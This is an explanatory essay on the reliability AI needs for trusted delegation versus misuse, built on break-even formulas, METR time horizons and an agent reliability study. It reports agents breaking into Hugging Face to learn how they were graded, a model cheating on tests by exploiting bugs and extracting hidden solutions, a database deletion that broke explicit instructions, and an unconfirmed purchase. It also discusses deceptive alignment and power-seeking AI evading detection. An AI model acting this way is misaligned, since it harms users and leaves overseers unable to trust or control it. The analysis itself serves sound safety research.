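# How reliable AI must be for beneficial use and for harmful use

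## The argument that slow feedback limits trusted use more than misuse

The reliability of an AI system is how consistently it succeeds across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Its capability is whether it can succeed at all. A system that drafts a sound contract on one attempt in three is capable of drafting contracts, but no law firm would let it send them to clients before a lawyer had read them.

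Some people argue that the need for reliability slows AI down wherever the stakes are high, because nobody hands consequential work to an unproven system, and proving one takes years. The usual reply is that some uses need far more reliability than others. A hospital has to trust nearly every dose its software recommends, while a fraudster who sends ten thousand messages can do well if a handful of people answer. If this is right, criminals could find an AI system useful long before hospitals could trust it, and slow adoption in the economy would be poor evidence that harm will also come slowly.

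### Why costly errors slow learning

The best-known version of the first view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to unfold over decades. They distinguish stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products. People and firms decide whether to adopt the products, and adoption spreads as workplaces, habits and laws change around them. Methods can improve very fast without speeding up the later stages much.

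Narayanan and Kapoor start with software that makes decisions about individuals, for instance by predicting who will commit a crime or which child is at risk of mistreatment. They had earlier listed about 50 such applications, most of which still run on simple statistical models that are decades old. They attribute much of the lag to safety, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will behave outside the tests. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, and so had already begun treating the condition the tool was meant to predict.

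The mechanism is clearest in a comparison of chess and driving. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself, with little more than the rules and enough computing power. Self-driving cars improved through broadly the same loop, but it took over two decades. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. AlphaZero could play as many games as its hardware allowed because losing harmed no one, whereas a car crash can kill someone, so safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving beyond the last.

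The feedback speed limit is the idea that AI improves slowly in consequential domains because it must learn from real use, and serious errors restrict how fast real use can grow. A system that fails too often gets a small trial, which reveals few of the rare failures. The next version is therefore only a little more trustworthy and gets only a slightly larger trial. As a result, Narayanan and Kapoor's "capability-reliability gap" closes slowly. They think the same gap is holding back AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions rather than just producing text. Booking travel and answering customers are much less dangerous than driving, but mistakes are still serious enough that a company cannot simply release agents widely to learn from their failures.

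Showing that a system is more reliable takes many more test runs. If a system fails on a fraction p of its runs, the chance that n independent runs pass without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a hundred runs, a tester needs about 300 runs in a row without a failure. For less than once in a million, the tester needs about three million. This may be quick if a computer can simulate the runs. It takes years if each run is a drive on a public road or a patient in a ward, and a substantial change to the system puts the earlier results in doubt. Even a long record without failures only counts if the test conditions match the conditions of use, which they did not for the sepsis tool.

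Other obstacles add to the delay. Much of what an organization knows is tacit, so no model can learn it by reading, and the loop may have to run again in each sector or even each firm. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy keep firms from pooling what they learn. Some knowledge, about drugs or economic policy for example, comes only from experiments on people, which societies will not let AI developers scale up at will.

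The argument covers only real-world applications "that cannot easily be simulated and in which errors are costly". Narayanan and Kapoor give translation as an example of an application that language models have made almost trivial to build. So the speed limit doesn't apply to tasks that lack those features, whether the tasks are worthwhile or criminal.

### From slow adoption to early failure

Narayanan and Kapoor also draw a conclusion about safety from how organizations adopt technology. They consider a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible takes the goal literally, acquires power to achieve it, and eventually consumes the resources that humans need to live. They object that nobody would have put such a system in a position to do this. Before it got access to consequential decisions, it would have had to perform reliably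 in less critical settings, and a system without common sense would fail there. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

The claim is mainly about institutions, which test a system each time they give it more responsibility and drop badly behaved ones early, when failures do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor add that market forces also weed out such systems, and cite four self-driving companies. Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and the best safety outcomes. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax, and Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Four companies are a small sample, but the mechanism is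 believable because investigators can usually trace a crash to a vehicle, and the company behind the vehicle bears the consequences.

The essay gives a counterexample to its own argument. Social media companies also deployed AI at scale, in the algorithms that choose what users see, and the essay says they arguably neglected safety without the market correcting them. One reason it gives is that it is very hard to attribute a social harm to a particular product. So the filter seems to work to the extent that whoever chose to deploy a system bears the consequences when it fails.

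It also assumes that early behaviour predicts later behaviour. A system that behaved well in tests but badly once it had power would pass every stage. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They treat deception as an engineering problem and argue that developers already test for it, that they can examine a model's internals, and that better AI helps with detection as well as with deceiving. This gives reason to hope that developers can make the filter work against deception, but it does not show that organizations will filter out deceptive systems simply by adopting technology in their usual way.

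### Who sets the bar

The reply is that people demand proof of reliability when they would suffer from a failure or have to answer for one, as a hospital administrator, insurer, regulator or customer would. Where no such person is involved, nobody demands proof. A criminal who writes fraudulent messages with AI decides for himself whether to use it. His victims bear the harm when he succeeds, and he loses almost nothing when a message fools nobody, so he has no reason to wait for a better tool, even though he would like one. An AI system that acts against its operators is similar in one respect, since it acts without anyone having agreed to trust it with that act.

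Writers on cybersecurity have long argued that defenders must protect every asset at all times, while human attackers need to succeed only once. The US National Academies repeated the point in a 2026 expert consultation on AI and cyber conflict. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats the unreliability of AI as a problem for "defenders and responsible actors", who have to deploy it in a safe and controlled way.

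The standard form of this argument is too simple, though, because some attacks also require reliability. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists among the advantages of offence that attackers need only one success and that defence requires reliability. The advantages it lists for defence include that attackers must penetrate all defences, that attacks take time and that offence risks escalation. "One success" can mean one lucky email or ten steps in a row without a fatal mistake, and the second requires a much more reliable AI system.

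So far the reply concerns only how good a system must be before someone uses it. The feedback speed limit is also a claim about how fast systems improve, and an attacker who accepts a low success rate might still be stuck with a tool that improves slowly. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the same think tank, gives a reason to doubt this in War on the Rocks' *Beneath the Surface*, a collection of expert comments from August 2026. He suggests that AI might improve faster at the cyber tasks that favour offence, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, because success there is self-evident. A developer can let a system attack target computers in a laboratory thousands of times and know at once which attempts worked, which makes learning to break into a machine more like learning chess than learning to drive. Withers offers this as a possibility, and it would not apply to every crime, because a laboratory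 cannot test as easily whether a stranger would have believed a lie.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's position in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the main point about misuse, so all this does not refute them there. They spelled this out in an exchange with the American journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised their essay and thought it fitted the economic evidence: GDP growth was average, unemployment was under 5 percent, and employment was still rising even among radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked vulnerable. He then asked what would follow if the essay were wrong.

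Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied to Thompson on 21 May in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. By their account, he accepts their view of the labour market but not their view of risk. He points to cyberattacks and biological threats, and argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its capabilities emerge without even its developers foreseeing them, which would justify extraordinary government action such as restricting what companies may release. They respond that readers had conflated two of their arguments. Their forecast for jobs depends on slow diffusion, but their view of misuse does not, because "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their view of misuse depends instead on the balance between offence and defence (whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability) and on resilience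 (a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it).

Their main precedent is automated bug-hunting. Tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program vast numbers of odd inputs to make it fail, have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders had deeper access to their own systems, and the tools became a standard part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were rough. When computer worms first spread across the internet, attackers briefly had a complete advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. On biological attacks, they stress that information alone is not enough, because attackers also need things such as materials, equipment and hands-on skill. None of this reasoning depends on AI being unreliable. They also estimate that openly available models trail the best ones by a few months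 at most, which leaves little time between a new capability and its use by criminals.

The original essay placed the main defences against misuse outside the model, such as in email filters and browser protections, and left military AI out of its analysis. The reply about reliability does more damage to other parts of the argument, starting with how Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarize their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so the speed of development should worry us less. A bank's decision to deploy AI is slow and involves lawyers, auditors and a trial period, which gives society time to react. But an attacker can sometimes deploy a model just by downloading it, and society then has little time to react.

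The passage on early failure is also open to challenge, and Narayanan and Kapoor have partly changed their minds about it. During the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents under evaluation gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay of September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. The admission about evaluation matters most for the filter, because the filter stands between testing and consequential use, and these agents did their damage during testing.

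Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that much of their view survives. The agents' behaviour was discovered while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, so in a sense they did fail early. This is a fair point, though the early failure happened on another company's servers. It also has a different basis from the original claim. Organizations caught the behaviour because the agents of 2026 were clumsy, and a more skilful system might not give the same warning.

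### Three claims to keep apart

The strongest form of the first claim is that beneficial use needs near-perfect reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor don't need a claim that strong, because their argument concerns delegation, where an AI system acts and someone lives with the result. Plenty of useful work doesn't involve delegation. They cite a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, when the technology was far from dependable, though they rightly add that this came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. People will evidently use an unreliable tool when they can quickly check the output and discard it. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on how hard it is to tell a good output from a bad one before anyone relies on it.

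The claim that harmful use does not need reliability depends on what attackers lose from a failure and gain from a success, which determine the lowest success rate that makes an attack worthwhile. That rate may differ for a spammer, someone who breaks into corporate networks and someone trying to grow a pathogen. A crime can also be hard even if it does not require reliable AI. In their September essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most cybercriminals are surprisingly low-tech and are held back by the difficulty of turning a break-in into money.

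The last and least well-supported of the three claims is that power-seeking by an AI, meaning that it gains access or resources its operators did not grant, is more like misuse than like trusted work. It is like misuse in that the AI needs nobody's approval for each attempt. But a fraudster whose message fails can send another a minute later, whereas an AI runs on computers that other people control, and they may shut down every copy if they detect one attempt. If they do, the AI has to be reliable enough to avoid detection almost every time. If they miss the attempt, or notice it and keep the system running, the AI's position is much closer to the fraudster's.

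## How low a success rate can be and still pay

The break-even success rate is the chance of success at which someone who uses an AI system neither gains nor loses on average. Let V be what a success is worth to the person making the attempt, and L what a failure costs that person. Each attempt also costs c to make and v to check, where checking means telling a good result from a bad one before anything depends on it. If attempts succeed with probability p, the average profit per attempt is

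pV − (1 − p)L − c − v

and this is zero when p equals

p* = (L + c + v) / (V + L).

The break-even success rate differs widely between two invented examples. A fraudster sends mass emails that cost $0.0001 each. He makes $50 when someone falls for one, loses nothing more when an email fails, and doesn't check the messages. His break-even rate is 0.0001/50, or one success in 500,000. A woman lets an AI agent pay her bills without checking the payments first. Each correct payment saves her $5 worth of time, each wrong one loses her $500, and running the agent costs $0.10 per payment. Her break-even rate is 500.10/505, or just over 99%.

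Almost all of the difference comes from L. A wrong payment costs the woman a hundred times what a correct one saves her, so she needs about a hundred correct payments for every wrong one to break even. If each failed email cost the fraudster one cent, perhaps because his provider kept closing his accounts, his break-even rate would rise a hundredfold, to about 1 in 5,000.

L includes harm to other people only if the person making the attempt has to pay for it, as a hospital usually does and an uncaught fraudster does not. The purpose of the attempt doesn't change the calculation. A charity that emails appeals for money has nearly the same break-even rate as the fraudster, although the charity could lose donors if a message offends them, while the fraudster has no reputation to damage.

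The formula gives an average over many attempts, so someone who can make only a few, or whom a single loss would ruin, needs a higher success rate. The user also has to estimate p. The bill payer needs about 300 faultless test payments before she can trust that her agent succeeds more than 99% of the time. The fraudster, by contrast, can measure his success rate by sending his messages, which cost $50 per half million.

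### Checking before anything takes effect

Suppose the bill payer now checks each payment before the agent sends it, which costs her $1 worth of time. If she spots every mistake, no wrong payment leaves her account and L falls to zero. Her break-even rate becomes (0.10 + 1)/5, or 22%, so she can profit from an agent that gets only one payment in four right. But a check that cost $4.90 would use up the whole gain from even a perfect agent.

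Trusted delegation, which means letting an AI system act without checking each result before it takes effect, starts to pay for this woman when the agent succeeds 99% of the time. But she does better by checking each result until the agent's success rate reaches 99.8%. A check costs v and saves her (1 − p)L on average, so it is worth making until the failure rate drops below v/L, which here is 1 in 500.

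A criminal can use checks in the same way. If he tries a break-in tool on his own copy of the target's software, he finds many of the tool's failures where they do him no harm. If the check misses some failures, part of L remains for him, as it does for her. Other uses leave no time for a check. A self-driving car can't wait for a person to approve each turn of the wheel, so its L stays large even if human attention is cheap.

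### Repeated attempts

Researchers who test AI systems distinguish pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Over ten attempts, an agent that succeeds half the time has a pass@k of 99.9% and a pass^k of 0.1%. A system that succeeds 10% of the time is more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts (65%) than a system that succeeds 90% of the time is to succeed in all ten (35%).

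A high pass@k is useful only if failures have little consequence and someone can recognize the success. The fraudster easily meets both conditions, since he ignores the people who don't reply and hears from those who do. Someone who asks an AI system for ten diagnoses of the same patient might get one correct answer but not know which one it is.

It is also generous to assume that repeated attempts at a task succeed or fail independently. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives an example on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

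Suppose the agent succeeded half the time on that remaining third, so that its overall success rate was 50%. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts per task would solve 98% of the tasks at least once. With METR's pattern, six attempts solve only about 66%, because retrying doesn't help with the third on which the agent always fails. But the pattern helps anyone who needs consistency. With independent attempts, the agent would succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of tasks, whereas with METR's pattern it does so on about a third. A user who can identify those tasks can rely on the agent for them.

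An agent that "always failed" a task may still be able to succeed at it. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all six runs more than half the time. Someone who can make hundreds of attempts may therefore solve some of the tasks that look impossible. However, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that treating the runs as independent is "certainly wrong". In one of their statistical models, each agent has its own success rate on each task, which all its runs on that task share.

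An attacker's chances therefore depend on whether he needs to succeed against one particular target. If he doesn't, he can move to a new target after each failure, and six different tasks of METR's kind would again give him a 98% chance of at least one success. If he wants one company's files, he may be stuck with a task on which his agent always fails. Switching targets helps less if they all share a defence, such as the same email filter.

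### Many steps in a row

Some tasks succeed only if every step does. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes all 20 steps of a task with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. If it got each step right only half the time, it would complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. An attacker could accept that success rate only if each attempt cost about as little as sending an email.

These figures assume that a single mistake ends the attempt. Suppose instead that the agent notices each failed step, the failure does no harm, and the agent tries the step once more. If the two tries are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time, so the agent completes all 20 steps 95% of the time. To reach the same result without retries, it would need to get each step right 99.75% of the time.

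Retrying helps less if failures are correlated. If a second try succeeds on only half of the failed steps, the chance of completing all 20 is 60%. An agent that doesn't notice its mistake won't retry, and an intruder whose mistake sets off an alarm may not get to. So the ability to recover from errors can matter as much as accuracy on each step, for both honest and criminal users.

### How success falls as tasks get longer

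METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled human takes to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR originally estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure indicates how hard the tasks are. The agent is typically several times faster than a human on the tasks it completes.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks. If a long task is a chain of many small steps, and failing any one of them fails the whole task, the agent has a constant chance of failing (a constant hazard rate) for each minute the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task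 has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life, because the chance of success halves each time the task grows by that length.

Under this model, the horizon at a success rate q is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. Someone content with a 1% chance of success could use the agent for tasks 6.6 times as long as the 50% horizon.

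Ord noticed that the constant hazard rate model did not fit humans well. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though Ord notes that mixing skilled and less skilled people in one curve would have a similar effect.

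Ord gave up the constant hazard rate for AI agents too after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data. As Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, an essay of February 2026, Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the time scale, and k sets how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. A k of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a k below 1 means the hazard rate falls. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6. For humans, k was about 0.37.

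Solving for t shows that the horizon at success rate q is (ln(q)/ln(0.5))^(1/k) times the 50% horizon. For q = 1%, the ratio of logarithms is 6.64, and raising it to the power 1/0.6 gives about 23. For q = 99%, 1/69 becomes about 1/1,160. Applied to GPT-5's original 50% horizon, the two models give these task lengths:

| Success rate needed | Constant hazard rate | Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
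| 1% | 15 hours | 54 hours |
| 10% | 7.6 hours | 17 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 7 seconds |

On the Weibull figures, GPT-5 can do almost nothing with 99% reliability, but someone who can accept 99 failures in every 100 attempts might get more than a week's work out of it.

The figures for 1% and 99% are extrapolations, though, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR fits a different curve, the log-logistic, which Hamilton says matches the data slightly better than the Weibull. The log-logistic also puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he accepts that the data are not enough to choose between them.

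Measured 80% horizons also don't settle whether a constant hazard rate or the Weibull predicts better. METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. That is close to the Weibull prediction. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. For its 80% horizon, a constant hazard rate predicts 19 minutes and the Weibull predicts 9.

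Some evidence for a falling hazard rate comes from outside METR's tests. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents succeed at the company's own research tasks. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the hazard rate were constant, doubling the length would square the chance of success, and the second figure would be 21%. The Weibull with k = 0.6 predicts 31%. The pattern was similar in March, when the figures were 23% and 13%. Squaring would give 5% for the longer tasks, and the Weibull 11%. However, researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they may give agents only the long tasks that suit them, which would raise the success rate on long tasks.

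A falling hazard rate could come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, rather than from agents making fewer mistakes as they get further into a task. Ord had already pointed out that such a mixture would produce a falling rate even if the rate were constant within each task, because the hard tasks end in failure early and the remaining tasks are mostly easy. METR's finding that GPT-5 always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others makes a mixture plausible.

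A 1% success rate on very long tasks may be less useful than it seems if it reflects a mixture of easier and harder tasks. The agent could be solving one task in a hundred nearly every time and never solving the other 99. An attacker with many possible targets could still profit by trying them all, but one who needed a particular target could not count on succeeding within a hundred attempts.

### From reliability to calendar time

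The gap between these horizons also suggests how much sooner AI could benefit a user who can tolerate failures than one who needs high reliability. Ord reports that k hardly changed as models improved, and that progress came from λ, which stretches the whole curve. If so, horizons at every success rate would grow by the same factor. METR's trends for the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, and METR expects similar trends at higher success rates.

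With k = 0.6, the 1% horizon is about 27,000 times as long as the 99% horizon, or nearly 15 doublings. METR at first found that horizons doubled every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on METR's chart at four months. At that rate, someone content with a 1% chance of success could use agents for tasks of a given length about five years before someone who needs 99%. With a constant hazard rate, the lead would be about three years.

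This estimate depends on the accuracy of the extrapolated tails and assumes that the doubling continues. It also assumes that honest users and attackers make one attempt and don't check the result. Honest users can accept a success rate far below 99% if they can easily check the output, and attackers need a rate above 1% if each failure does them serious harm. The lead of several years therefore applies only to tasks where honest users have no easy check and attackers lose nothing by failing.

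### What METR's horizons can and cannot show

METR's original chart ends with Claude Mythos Preview, from the AI company Anthropic. When METR added an early version of the model on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the model's 50% horizon is best read as 16 hours or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads the model's 80% horizon from METR's chart as four hours. On these readings, requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% cuts the length of task the model can do to a quarter or less.

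METR does not report a 99% horizon. To measure one accurately, it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, for which it is hard to get reliable human times. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If a design mistake made one task in fifty impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

The horizons METR does report are also rough. In March 2026, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human task times METR uses, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the horizons' growth rate is much more certain than their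 length.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take a human 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI agents than tasks that take 2 minutes. Within that range, a small change in the required success rate can change the horizon a lot. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in this range, so the exact ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons deserves little weight.

In June 2026, METR tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat (METR, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, and METR considered none of them reliable. An agent may therefore pass an automatic check without doing the task.

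In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

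METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR warns that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole, and that horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. So the chart is most informative about work where success is easy to recognize, such as getting a program to run or breaking into a test machine.

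Naam compares the chart with what AI companies report about their own work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend to current models gives task lengths 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures length, since a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than the skilled outsiders METR hires. Naam attributes the remaining factor of three or four to the messiness of real work.

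Success rates depend on the kind of work as well as its length. In OpenAI's figures, agents working on their own succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those launching them, and 25% of those writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

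## Office, medical and legal work handed to AI

How reliable an AI agent must be before someone can hand it office work depends mostly on how much harm its mistakes can do. In two incidents in 2025, agents broke similar kinds of rules but did very different amounts of harm. In July, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted an entire production database (the live data that a service runs on), although its instructions explicitly forbade such changes. Some months earlier, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler had asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, to find cheap eggs. It made a $31.43 purchase without asking him, which broke OpenAI's rule that users must confirm purchases first.

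Suppose a successful search for eggs saves Fowler $5 worth of time and an unwanted purchase costs him the full $31.43. If running the agent costs nothing, it must succeed 86% of the time for him to break even. If a database job saves its owner $50 and a deletion costs $100,000, the agent must succeed 99.95% of the time for the owner to break even.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use both incidents to argue that the usual score for an agent, the share of test tasks it completes, leaves out much of what a user needs to know. The score counts a deleted database and a badly formatted answer as equal failures. It also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. If the failures are consistent, a person can do those tasks and give the agent the rest.

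### Twelve measures of reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote this study, and they had already argued that the gap it measures exists. The team chose its measures before running the experiments so that this expectation would not influence the choice. It took the measures from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where failures can kill people and engineers assess the same four properties under different names.

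Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Safety, in the study's narrow sense, is how rarely the agent breaks rules and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

The team split these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1. Outcome consistency, for example, is (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The robustness measures divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The scores below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard.

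| Dimension | Measure | What a high score means | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Runs of the same task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Types of action | Runs use the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Runs take those actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Runs use similar amounts of time and money | 0.68–0.81 |
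| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats or tool interfaces change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy holds up when someone rephrases the instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
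| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence is close to the actual result, task by task | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | The agent breaks no rules on most tasks | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | Broken rules do little harm | 0.39–0.88 |

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from early-2024 models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on two benchmarks. The team used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers by changing bookings and issuing refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

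Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also rephrased the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used another model, GPT-4o, to check the records for rule violations and rate how serious they were, so the safety scores depend on that model's judgement.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

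Accuracy across the 15 agents ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide rare disasters.

An agent can get a fairly high reliability score while failing most of its tasks. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than an agent that was right 71% of the time, because it failed so consistently. This makes the ranges of accuracy and reliability scores hard to compare. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the error rate falls by about three quarters, from 83% to 20%, while the gap to perfect reliability falls by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. Reliability therefore improves less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the raw scores.

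Fortune (2026), citing an earlier version of the study, reported that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the other. That version mistakenly gave a consistency score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree. The team has since corrected the mistake and blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including copies of the benchmark online. The general pattern remained after these changes. Newer models were much more accurate and slightly more reliable on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

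Even the best agents are often inconsistent. The most accurate one scored 0.85 for outcome consistency, meaning its five runs disagreed on roughly a fifth of the tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. If an agent sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock, an interruption could leave the customer charged for goods that are never sent.

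Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well. Rephrased instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that interprets a question slightly differently may start a completely different web search.

The results on confidence matter most to a user who has to decide what to check. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matches how often they succeed overall. But many models' confidence still doesn't show which particular answers are wrong. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 for discrimination, barely better than chance. The bill payer from the earlier example could check only the doubtful payments if the agent's confidence identified them, but with an agent like this one she has to check every payment or none.

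Recent models also break fewer rules. The most accurate agent broke at least one rule on about 1% of tasks, compared with a third of tasks for the least accurate. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that different supporting software could change the results. Their evidence shows that a more accurate agent is not necessarily more dependable, but it can't show whether an agent is dependable enough for a particular job.

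### How many nines

High enough accuracy would make most of these measures irrelevant, since an agent that never fails is consistent by definition. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the necessary accuracy at 99.9% to 99.999% for autonomous agents in high-stakes use. They don't think agents built on language models are on track to reach it.

The break-even formula gives a threshold of 99.9% if the loss from a failure is about a thousand times the gain from a success, and 99.999% if it is a hundred thousand times the gain. These thresholds are plausible for the production database but too strict for much office work. For example, an airline that saves $5 of staff time on each request and loses $200 on each wrong refund breaks even at just under 98%.

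Safety engineers set even stricter targets. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. SIL 4, the strictest safety level for industrial control systems, requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, according to Rabanser and colleagues.

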